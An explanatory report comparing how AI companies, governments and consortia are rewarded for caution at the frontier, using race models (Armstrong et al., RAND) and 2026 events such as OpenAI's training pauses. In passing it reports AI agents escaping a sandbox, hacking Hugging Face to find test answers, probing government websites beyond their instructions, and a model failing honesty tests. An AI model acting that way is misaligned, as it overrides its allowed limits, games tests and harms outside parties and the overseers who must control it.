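# Comparing the Safety Incentives of Companies, Governments and Consortia at the AI Frontier

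## Which lead-holders are compared, and on what?

Frontier AI is the most capable AI that exists at a given time, whether or not its developers have released it. A few private companies build it today. Governments could build it too, alone or together, and people who study AI governance disagree about which kind of organisation would take the most care with it. Much of the disagreement concerns safety incentives, meaning anything that rewards the people who set the pace of development for being careful or penalises them for being careless.

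Frontier developers are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people can do. Superintelligence would far exceed the best human experts at virtually all tasks. Alignment means both making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend and the research needed to do so. Current alignment methods are imperfect, so a developer that rushes to superintelligence may build a system whose aims nobody has been able to check.

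The lead-holder is the organisation that controls the most capable AI and decides how fast to develop it further. Its lead is the time its nearest rival would need to match the lead-holder's current AI, usually measured in months.

### Why a delay is worth most near the end

If AI takes over AI research, each generation of systems can help build the next one faster. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on who should control AGI, argues that this process could quickly turn AGI into superintelligence, and that the first project to get there might be able to automate nearly the whole economy or disarm rival militaries. The note presents these examples as speculative and also lists less dramatic outcomes, such as bottlenecks that slow progress and let competitors catch up.

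A mistake could become irreversible in the period just before superintelligence. Until then, people can usually withdraw a faulty model and retrain it, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims might prevent them. Researchers also learn more about superintelligence by testing a system one step short of it than by running the same tests on a much weaker model. Three extra months of alignment work would therefore have been less useful in 2023, when they would have gone into early chatbots.

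Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that the frontrunner in AI development may need to pause once its systems reach some critical level, so that its alignment team can build and test further safeguards. It has less room to pause when a less scrupulous rival is close behind. The resulting pressure to cut safety work is usually called race dynamics.

Unfortunately, a delay may become riskier for the lead-holder as it becomes more valuable. According to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), the top companies are within a few months of each other, but once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months will mean a much larger gap in capability. A lead-holder that let a rival past at that stage could fall much further behind than it would today. All of this assumes that there is a brink. Someone who regards AGI as one more general-purpose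 technology, a view Bostrom also considers, would see little point in a delay and would welcome the competition.

### Three kinds of lead-holder

Forethought divides the organisations that might build AGI into private companies, projects led by a single government, and consortia. A consortium is a project that several governments own and oversee jointly, with or without companies as partners.

| | Private company | Single government | Consortium |
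|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Shareholders | One state | Several states |
| Who can order a halt | The chief executive or board, and the host government from outside | The head of government, or a legislature that withholds money | The member states, under their voting rules |
| Who pays for a delay | Shareholders, including staff with shares | Taxpayers, and officials who promised a national lead | The member states, in agreed shares |
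| Who pays for an accident | Shareholders up to their stake, the public beyond it | Citizens, and foreigners who have no vote | People in member states, and people outside them |

Formal power to order a halt can be hard to use in practice. A legislature can withhold money only from a project it knows about, and Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it after President Roosevelt's death. In a consortium, the power to halt a project depends heavily on the voting rules. Intelsat, an intergovernmental body that built a global satellite network, gave its members votes in proportion to their investment and use, added a second chamber with one vote per country, and required supermajorities for certain decisions. The effect of such rules on caution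 in an AI project would depend on whether a supermajority was needed to start the next training run or to stop it.

An accident involving superintelligence could harm everyone, including the chief executive and the president, so each kind of decision-maker has a personal reason to be careful. They differ more in how much they could gain by hurrying and in how likely they think such an accident is. Their incentives to avoid smaller accidents differ more sharply. A company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and an American government project would, by Bostrom's figures, leave nearly 96% of the world's population without ownership or influence.

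Few real cases fit only one of the three categories of company, government and consortium. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was partly under government command in the second half of June 2026, though its shareholders still owned it. The US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban would also have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut the models off for every user. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that access had returned by 1 July and that Anthropic had said it would let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

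Soft nationalisation is government control of companies through contracts, orders and oversight, without a change of ownership. American arms makers have long operated under something close to it. Bostrom notes that the government typically holds no stake in firms such as Lockheed Martin, but it is their main buyer, places its own staff in their plants and can make them fill its orders first.

The Genesis Mission is mixed in the opposite way, since the US Department of Energy sets the goals but contractors supply much of the machinery and labour. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an effort under the department to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Eleven partners have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chip designer Nvidia, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools,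 compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Companies also outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofit organisations in the first 278 team awards. The partners' forum is called the Genesis Mission Consortium, but it is a public-private partnership, not a joint project of several governments.

In mixed cases it helps to ask who could have stopped a particular decision. The June order concerned access to two finished models, so Anthropic still decided what to train next. That division may not last, since Forethought expects that if a private company reached AGI first, its government would step in, leading to a government-led project set up in haste. The company's careful habits might then have little effect when they mattered most.

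### What counts as caution

Slowing down means stopping or postponing work that would make AI more capable. OpenAI announced two pauses in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test models. In September OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. Hours later it paused training again and said it would resume only with additional safeguards, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It has since resumed. Both pauses followed an incident, so they are good evidence that OpenAI will stop after something goes wrong, but weaker evidence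 that it would stop beforehand.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for a slowdown, as Condon noted, but this doesn't commit either company to anything. Delayed releases are harder to judge. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected users first and only later offered the public Fable, a version with more safeguards. This approach protects the public from misuse, but it does not by itself slow the approach to superintelligence, because a company can still use a model it holds back from the public to build the next one.

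A lead-holder invests in alignment when it moves staff, computing power or money into alignment research, in amounts that outsiders can compare with its spending on capability. Safety budgets usually cover other things too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its account of its August decisions, lists alignment research alongside securing research environments and monitoring models' written reasoning. The safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also include sandboxes and close monitoring. These measures can limit the damage a misaligned model does and reveal that something is wrong, but they don't change the model's aims.

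Outside scrutiny is examination by people the lead-holder does not control, who can publish what they find or force a change. In November 2026 OpenAI described a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The publication protocol matters because assessors who could report only to management would not meet the definition.

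Outsiders can also scrutinize a company without being invited. Two months earlier, Transluce had said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. Anthropic's promise to submit models for federal testing also counts as scrutiny, because even if federal reviewers might publish nothing, their government had just shown that it could force a change.

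Some measures belong under more than one heading. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such a rule slows a developer down only when inadequate documentation stops a run. The rule also counts as scrutiny if outsiders judge the documents.

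### Developers and regulators

Bostrom divides AGI governance into the ownership and control of a project and the rules that governments impose on the sector. A government can have both roles, but its incentives differ between them, so one that regulates carefully may still be careless with its own project. When it delays a company's project, the company bears most of the loss, while officials can claim credit for averting a danger. When it delays its own, it gives up some of the prestige and military advantage for which it started the project, and any official who wants a halt may have to overrule a superior.

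The US government's conduct in 2026 illustrates the gap. In June the administration restricted Anthropic's models because it feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. In September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing the country's lead over China. The two positions are compatible, since the first limits who may use the AI and the second protects the pace at which companies build it. The June order is evidence of how the government regulates, but poor evidence of how it would run its own frontier project.

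Joint bodies can also be regulators or developers. The International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear technology held by others, and an AI agency on that model would be a regulator. A project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be a developer, and another body's good inspection record would not be evidence of its safety. Companies write rules too. After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common industry scale for rating the severity of breaches of a model's safeguards. Even an excellent scale could be little evidence of how carefully Anthropic trains its own models.

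### Only companies have held the lead

Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no national government or international governance organisation was publicly known to operate a frontier AGI effort. That still appears to be true in December 2026, though a secret project is possible. American companies produce the most powerful models, according to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), which also notes that some people advocate creating a joint frontier project among middle powers (broadly, influential countries other than the United States and China). None of those countries can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), so a consortium is the likelier route for them. The Genesis Mission is a large government project, but the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) presents it as a scientific platform.

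The evidence is lopsided. Companies have worked at the frontier, and the press has reported many of their mistakes there. Governments and consortia have not held the lead, so we don't know what faults they would have as lead-holders. Judgments about them have to rest on how they regulate AI and how they have run other dangerous technologies. The companies' record is also limited because it all comes from before superintelligence, when a short pause puts far less at risk for the company that makes it than the same pause might when superintelligence is close.

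## When does it pay a lead-holder to slow down?

Slowing down makes the lead-holder's system less likely to go wrong but gives a rival more time to finish first. Game theorists have tried to work out when the added safety is worth the added risk of losing. Their models don't distinguish companies from governments, but they show which differences between the two would matter.

### A race between teams

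*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from 0 to a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If one team has a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9, and another has 1.2 and 0.4, the less capable team wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

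The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. In this example the winner runs a 60% risk of disaster, whereas the stronger team would have run a 10% risk. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, a team's own success is worth 1, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

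Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team could gain by changing only its own choice. They imagine the teams reaching it gradually, each reducing its safety level slightly in response to the others. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all n teams are equally likely to win. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but also runs more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. Here μ is the maximum capability and e is the level of enmity between teams. With a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams would each choose 0.2.

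The result is different if all the teams know one another's capabilities. The strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, again up to a limit of 1. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than the leader's advantage in capability. The extra danger makes this not worthwhile if the leader is no more cautious than the formula allows. A lead of 0.3 therefore permits a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half that enmity. The enmity in the formula is the runner-up's, so a lead-holder can be more careful if its rivals trust it than if they fear it.

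The table applies the model's formulas to a maximum capability of 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk whenever the risk is above zero. Extra teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

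Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind it, has more reason to gamble than a team that knows neither. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know every team's capability take fewer risks than teams that know only their own. Today's developers can judge one another's released models fairly well from benchmark scores, but they know much less about unreleased ones.

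The model probably makes caution look more effective than it is, because a team can eliminate the risk by taking full precautions, which nobody can yet promise for superintelligence. The model also gives every team the same enmity, so it can't be used to predict what happens when a company races a government.

### RAND's two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models the race as a game in which two countries each make a single choice. Each picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risks, without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to build AGI. The winner receives a payoff of A and the loser B. If only one country accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, the extra danger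 reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, so each country will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

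Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Accelerating alone then brings an average gain of 20 before subtracting c. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, though they would have got 60 each if both had been careful. If c is 30, a country that accelerates while the other is careful gets 50, less than the 60 it would have got by staying careful.

In this model, a country loses c even if it was careful and won. Its caution therefore does not make it safer once its rival has accelerated, and each country always accelerates when it expects the other to. A real lead-holder may have more reason to be careful, because its system could still be safer than the one its rival is rushing to build.

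RAND's researchers also let the race run over many rounds. In each round there is a chance p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect a return on their weaker AI. If each country fixes its pace at the start, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Here C is a country's return per round when both are cautious, and F is its return when it accelerates alone. With the figures above and c at 10, the term in square brackets is 10. Caution then has to earn 1.1 more per round than acceleration if p is 0.9, 10 more if p is 0.5, and 40 more if p is 0.2. Ordinary commercial reasons for care, such as keeping customers' trust, would therefore count for less as AGI gets closer. But if the danger is so large that c exceeds the gain from accelerating, the bracket is negative and the approach of AGI strengthens the case for caution.

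Countries can also threaten each other by agreeing that both will hold back until one accelerates, after which both would accelerate for good. Such a threat works only if each can detect the other's cheating, so Abraham and colleagues put a lot of weight on verification. This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because RAND's countries need to know how carefully a rival is working, whereas the teams in the earlier model become reckless when they learn how capable a rival is. Inspectors might still find it hard to report on how carefully a country is working without revealing how capable it is.

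Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that the major powers face a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that a race makes war and loss of control over AI more likely, and that both would harm the winner too. They doubt that building AGI first would let a country dominate the rest. In RAND's terms, they think c is larger and A − B smaller than advocates of racing suppose. They also argue that a country can't treat its opponent's choice as fixed, because its own decision to race makes the opponent more likely to race.

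RAND's model assumes that the two countries have identical payoffs and that each country's companies follow its lead. RAND acknowledges that a country would choose differently if it valued first place more highly or could push more of the risk onto others. One would expect companies, states and consortia to differ in these ways.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If a lead-holder rushes, it is sure to finish first but runs a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it delays, its own risk falls to 10%, but a rival wins with probability q. The rival is less careful, so its victory carries a 30% risk.

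The lead-holder values its own safe success at W = 100. A catastrophe costs it L, counting only the harm that the people in charge take into account. A rival's safe success is worth R to it, which can be negative. Delay pays if

(1 − q)(0.9W − 0.1L) + q(0.7R − 0.3L) > 0.8W − 0.2L

The left side is the average result of delaying and the right side is the result of rushing. Solving for q gives the break-even overtaking risk, the highest chance of losing the lead at which the lead-holder still gains by waiting:

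q = (W + L)/(9W + 2L − 7R)

A public-minded decision-maker counts the whole loss from a catastrophe (L = 100) and would get some benefit from a rival's success (R = 20). For it, rushing is worth 80 − 20 = 60. Delaying is worth 90 − 10 = 80 if it keeps the lead and 14 − 30 = −16 if it doesn't. With no risk of being overtaken, delaying is therefore worth 20 more than rushing, and each percentage point of risk reduces that advantage by 0.96. The two options are equally good when the risk is 20/96, or about 20.8%.

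| Decider | L | R | Rush | Delay and win | Delay and lose | Break-even overtaking risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-minded decider | 100 | 20 | 60 | 80 | −16 | 20.8% |
| Company that feels little of the public's loss | 20 | 20 | 76 | 88 | 8 | 15% |
| State that dreads its rival | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80 | −100 | 11.1% |

The company is less patient than the public-minded decider because most of the harm it would prevent falls on other people. It gains only 12 from a successful delay, while the public-minded decider gains 20. The fearful state cares as much about a catastrophe as the public-minded decider does and also gains 20, but it is the least patient of the three because it would see losing the race as a disaster.

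These differences depend on a single ratio, (W − R)/(W + L), which is the enmity of Armstrong and colleagues on a different scale. It compares how much a decider minds losing with how much it minds a catastrophe. The public-minded decider has an enmity of 0.4, the company 0.67 and the fearful state 1. A company can thus behave like a fairly hostile competitor without feeling hostile to its rivals, because it would bear so little of the harm from a catastrophe.

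A consortium with the same values as the public-minded decider could find it easier to wait, because some of its possible rivals would be members. Suppose two rivals each have an independent 12% chance of overtaking the leader during the delay. The chance that at least one does so is 22.6%, slightly too high for a public-minded decider working alone to justify waiting. If one of the rivals joins the project, the chance falls to 12% and the delay is clearly worthwhile.

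A consortium's advantage in slowing down depends on its members staying in. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models a race between states and companies in which each player loses security as its rivals advance. In this race, cooperation can last if the players gain enough from shared knowledge, can afford audits and face credible punishment for cheating. Core members of Young's hypothetical consortium would share their models and be cut off if they broke the rules. Young assumes that an audit catches a cheat 80% of the time, which may be optimistic for secret software projects. A consortium would also lose some of its advantage if its voting rules made it slow to resume work after a delay had served its purpose.

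### How other assumptions change the order

The company would accept a higher risk of being overtaken than the state only because of the values chosen for them. If the state did not fear its rival and set R at 20, its break-even risk would be 20.8%, above the company's 15%. A state that still feared its rival would also exceed the company's figure if it feared a catastrophe three times as much, since L = 300 gives 18.2%. If losing would ruin the company, so that R was −100 with L still at 20, its break-even risk would fall to 7.3% and it would rank last.

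A chief executive who expects to die in the same catastrophe as everyone else may set L at 100, whatever the shareholders stand to lose, and would then be as patient as the public-minded decider. A consortium of allies formed to beat a common enemy might have the values of the fearful state, in which case the 12% overtaking risk in the earlier example would be slightly too high for it to slow down.

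A decider's opinion of its rival's safety work matters more for some deciders than for others. If deciders put the risk from a rival's victory at 10% instead of 30%, the public-minded decider's break-even figure would rise to 27.8% and the company's to 16.7%. The fearful state's would stay at 11.1%, because it regards a rival's safe success and a catastrophe as equally bad. Making such a state more patient would require convincing it that a rival's victory would be tolerable.

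How much the delay reduces the risk matters even more than who decides. If waiting cut the risk from 20% to 18% instead of to 10%, the break-even figures would be 5% for the public-minded decider, 3.4% for the company and 2.4% for the fearful state. Optimism also lowers the break-even figure. If the public-minded decider thought all three risks were a tenth as large, it would accept an overtaking risk of only 2.5%. Two lead-holders with identical interests could therefore make opposite choices because one has more faith in its engineers.

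### How large are the leads now?

The leading American companies are only months apart, as Cotra noted, and recent scores suggest that the gap between their released models can be even smaller. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports October results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was second with 55.

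Estimates of the American lead over China vary widely. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

Moonshot's release of an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July started an argument about whether the gap had closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought it had shrunk to weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Mowshowitz (2026) thought the model was at least four months behind, and more likely six, in *On Kimi K3*. In November, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

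Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) used 17 benchmarks to assess open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They were eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, but only four to six months behind on public ones. Mowshowitz likewise suspected that Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use. The shortest estimates of the lead are therefore probably too short.

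*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate for downloadable models. It measures an open model's gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day for every day without a better open model. Since Kimi is Chinese, the American lead over China can't be longer than 93 days on this index.

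Downloadable models have been further behind in hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch AI put that gap at six to seven months in October. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

To use these leads in the worked example, we must convert them from months into a probability of losing. Suppose that halving the risk takes three months of extra alignment work. Suppose also that a rival m months behind is equally likely to catch up at any point in the next 2m months, and that it wins if it catches up during the delay. The chance of being overtaken is then 3/(2m), and each decider needs a different lead before the delay is worthwhile.

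| Decider | Break-even overtaking risk | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Public-minded decider | 20.8% | 7.2 months |
| Company that feels little of the public's loss | 15% | 10 months |
| State that dreads its rival | 11.1% | 13.5 months |

A company whose nearest competitor is three months behind faces a 50% risk of being overtaken, far too high for any of these decision-makers. On these assumptions, a long voluntary delay makes little sense for a single American company, although OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 after accidents. Cotra notes that a policy of keeping several companies level would prevent any one from becoming too powerful, but would also leave each with less time for alignment.

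A government that could halt all its own companies at once would risk being overtaken only by foreign rivals. With a seven-month lead over China, the US government would face a 21% risk of being overtaken. That is almost exactly the break-even risk for a public-minded decision-maker, but nearly twice what a fearful state would accept. With a three-month lead, the figure on Raschka's index, the risk would again be 50%. The case for an American pause depends heavily on which estimate of China's position is right.

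A consortium that included both countries would have to worry mainly about outsiders, who could start from a downloaded model about three months behind the public frontier. They would still need enough chips and skilled staff to build something better, so their chance of winning is probably much lower than one would expect from the three-month gap.

The Chinese threat may be smaller than the benchmarks imply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mowshowitz describes Kimi K3 as somewhat distilled, meaning that Moonshot trained it partly on the outputs of stronger models. A follower that relies on this method would slow down if the lead-holder stopped releasing new models. But these benchmark comparisons cover only released models, and Raschka points out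 that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a lead-holder can't tell from public scores how close its rivals' unreleased systems are.

A useful delay may also become shorter if AI speeds up all research, since alignment researchers may get more done each week. Suppose they could do three months' work in three weeks while the rival stayed three months behind. The risk of being overtaken would fall to 11.5%, which is low enough for the company and the public-minded decider to wait but slightly too high for the fearful state. If AI speeds up capability research much more than alignment research, the lead-holder will still need a long delay.

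## Does market competition leave AI companies room to slow down?

The company in the worked example was impatient because its decision-makers counted only a fifth of the harm that public-minded decision-makers would. Real AI companies have other reasons to hurry, because they need investors' money and their customers can leave. Even so, OpenAI halted some of its most important work twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run. These decisions are the best guide to how long a company can delay without losing too many investors or customers.

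### What a delay costs a company

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That works out at about $2.09 of spending for each dollar of revenue, and a loss of about $118 million a day. Investors cover the losses because they expect much better models and much larger sales. A pause would delay both, but most of OpenAI's costs would continue because it has already hired its researchers and committed to paying for chips.

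Anthropic now has to satisfy stock market investors as well. It had gone public by late November, as Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. A listed company's share price can fall within minutes of news of a delay, and executives and staff who own shares lose money too. Some investors would still gain from caution. A pension fund invested across the whole economy could lose more from a wave of AI-driven hacking than it would ever make from one AI company, but such a fund rarely has a say in when a training run starts.

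Customers can also move to a competitor. Many businesses use a model through a programming interface, and switching may take little more than some software changes and testing. Demand follows new releases closely. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, soon after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, heavy use of the model had led OpenAI to temporarily stop selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

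OpenAI's annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, then levelled off. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI, however, describes its revenue as "rapidly growing". The flat months came just after a halt in training and a cancelled launch, which is what one would expect if delays hurt sales. This is weak evidence, because rivals' new models could have slowed sales growth even without the halt.

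Frontier models come out very often. Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November was its fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October, but three weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. A company that misses one round of releases may lose weeks of sales, but it doesn't necessarily lose its lead, because it can keep improving an unreleased model. Commercial pressure therefore affects release dates most directly, while the fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first affects training. When superintelligence is close, a delay in training would matter more than a delay in release.

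Finally, much of the harm from a careless company falls on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to a later lawsuit, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (summarised in Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

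OpenAI said the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion, but paying ChatGPT users had no reason to notice it. A company concerned only with sales would have had little reason to spend money preventing it. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Office of the Attorney General objected that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

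### From promises to pauses

Under a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train models beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

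This is the overtaking problem from the worked example, and the argument is sound if the rivals are close behind and less careful. But any company can believe this of its rivals, and if they all withdraw their promises for that reason, they end up in RAND's prisoner's dilemma. The narrower promise may also seldom apply, since a company whose nearest rival is weeks behind can easily doubt that it is leading. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its commitment to scaling safely hasn't changed.

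In the summer, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still required the company to have sufficient safeguards in place once a model under development reached the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, even if the company had no plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

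Two events tested the rule within three weeks. Straight after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI suspended the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

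On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident had made the work more urgent.

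It is hard to say how large this pause was. Some work, including many uses of Astra, stayed suspended for longer than the "two weeks" that ended on 18 August, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Some of the cost is permanent, because the company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

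The next halt was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the public internet, which it was not supposed to be able to do. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. The company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), gives the 20 September incident as the trigger, although news of the halt followed OpenAI's disclosure about government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Condon reported that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, having warned that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

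During the halt, OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. The timing may have made the decision more attractive, but OpenAI still gave up a launch because of its own tests, before the model had caused a public scandal.

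Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. He also said that no specific security incident had prompted the decision, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). From now on, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

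### How much did the pauses slow anyone down?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at most five weeks after first warning about it. The company gave that warning on 7 August, confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model was its first at the Critical level, and had released it by 11 September. OpenAI used the slowdown to add stronger safeguards before the release. Still, the Critical level in practice set requirements for a launch, and OpenAI met them within weeks.

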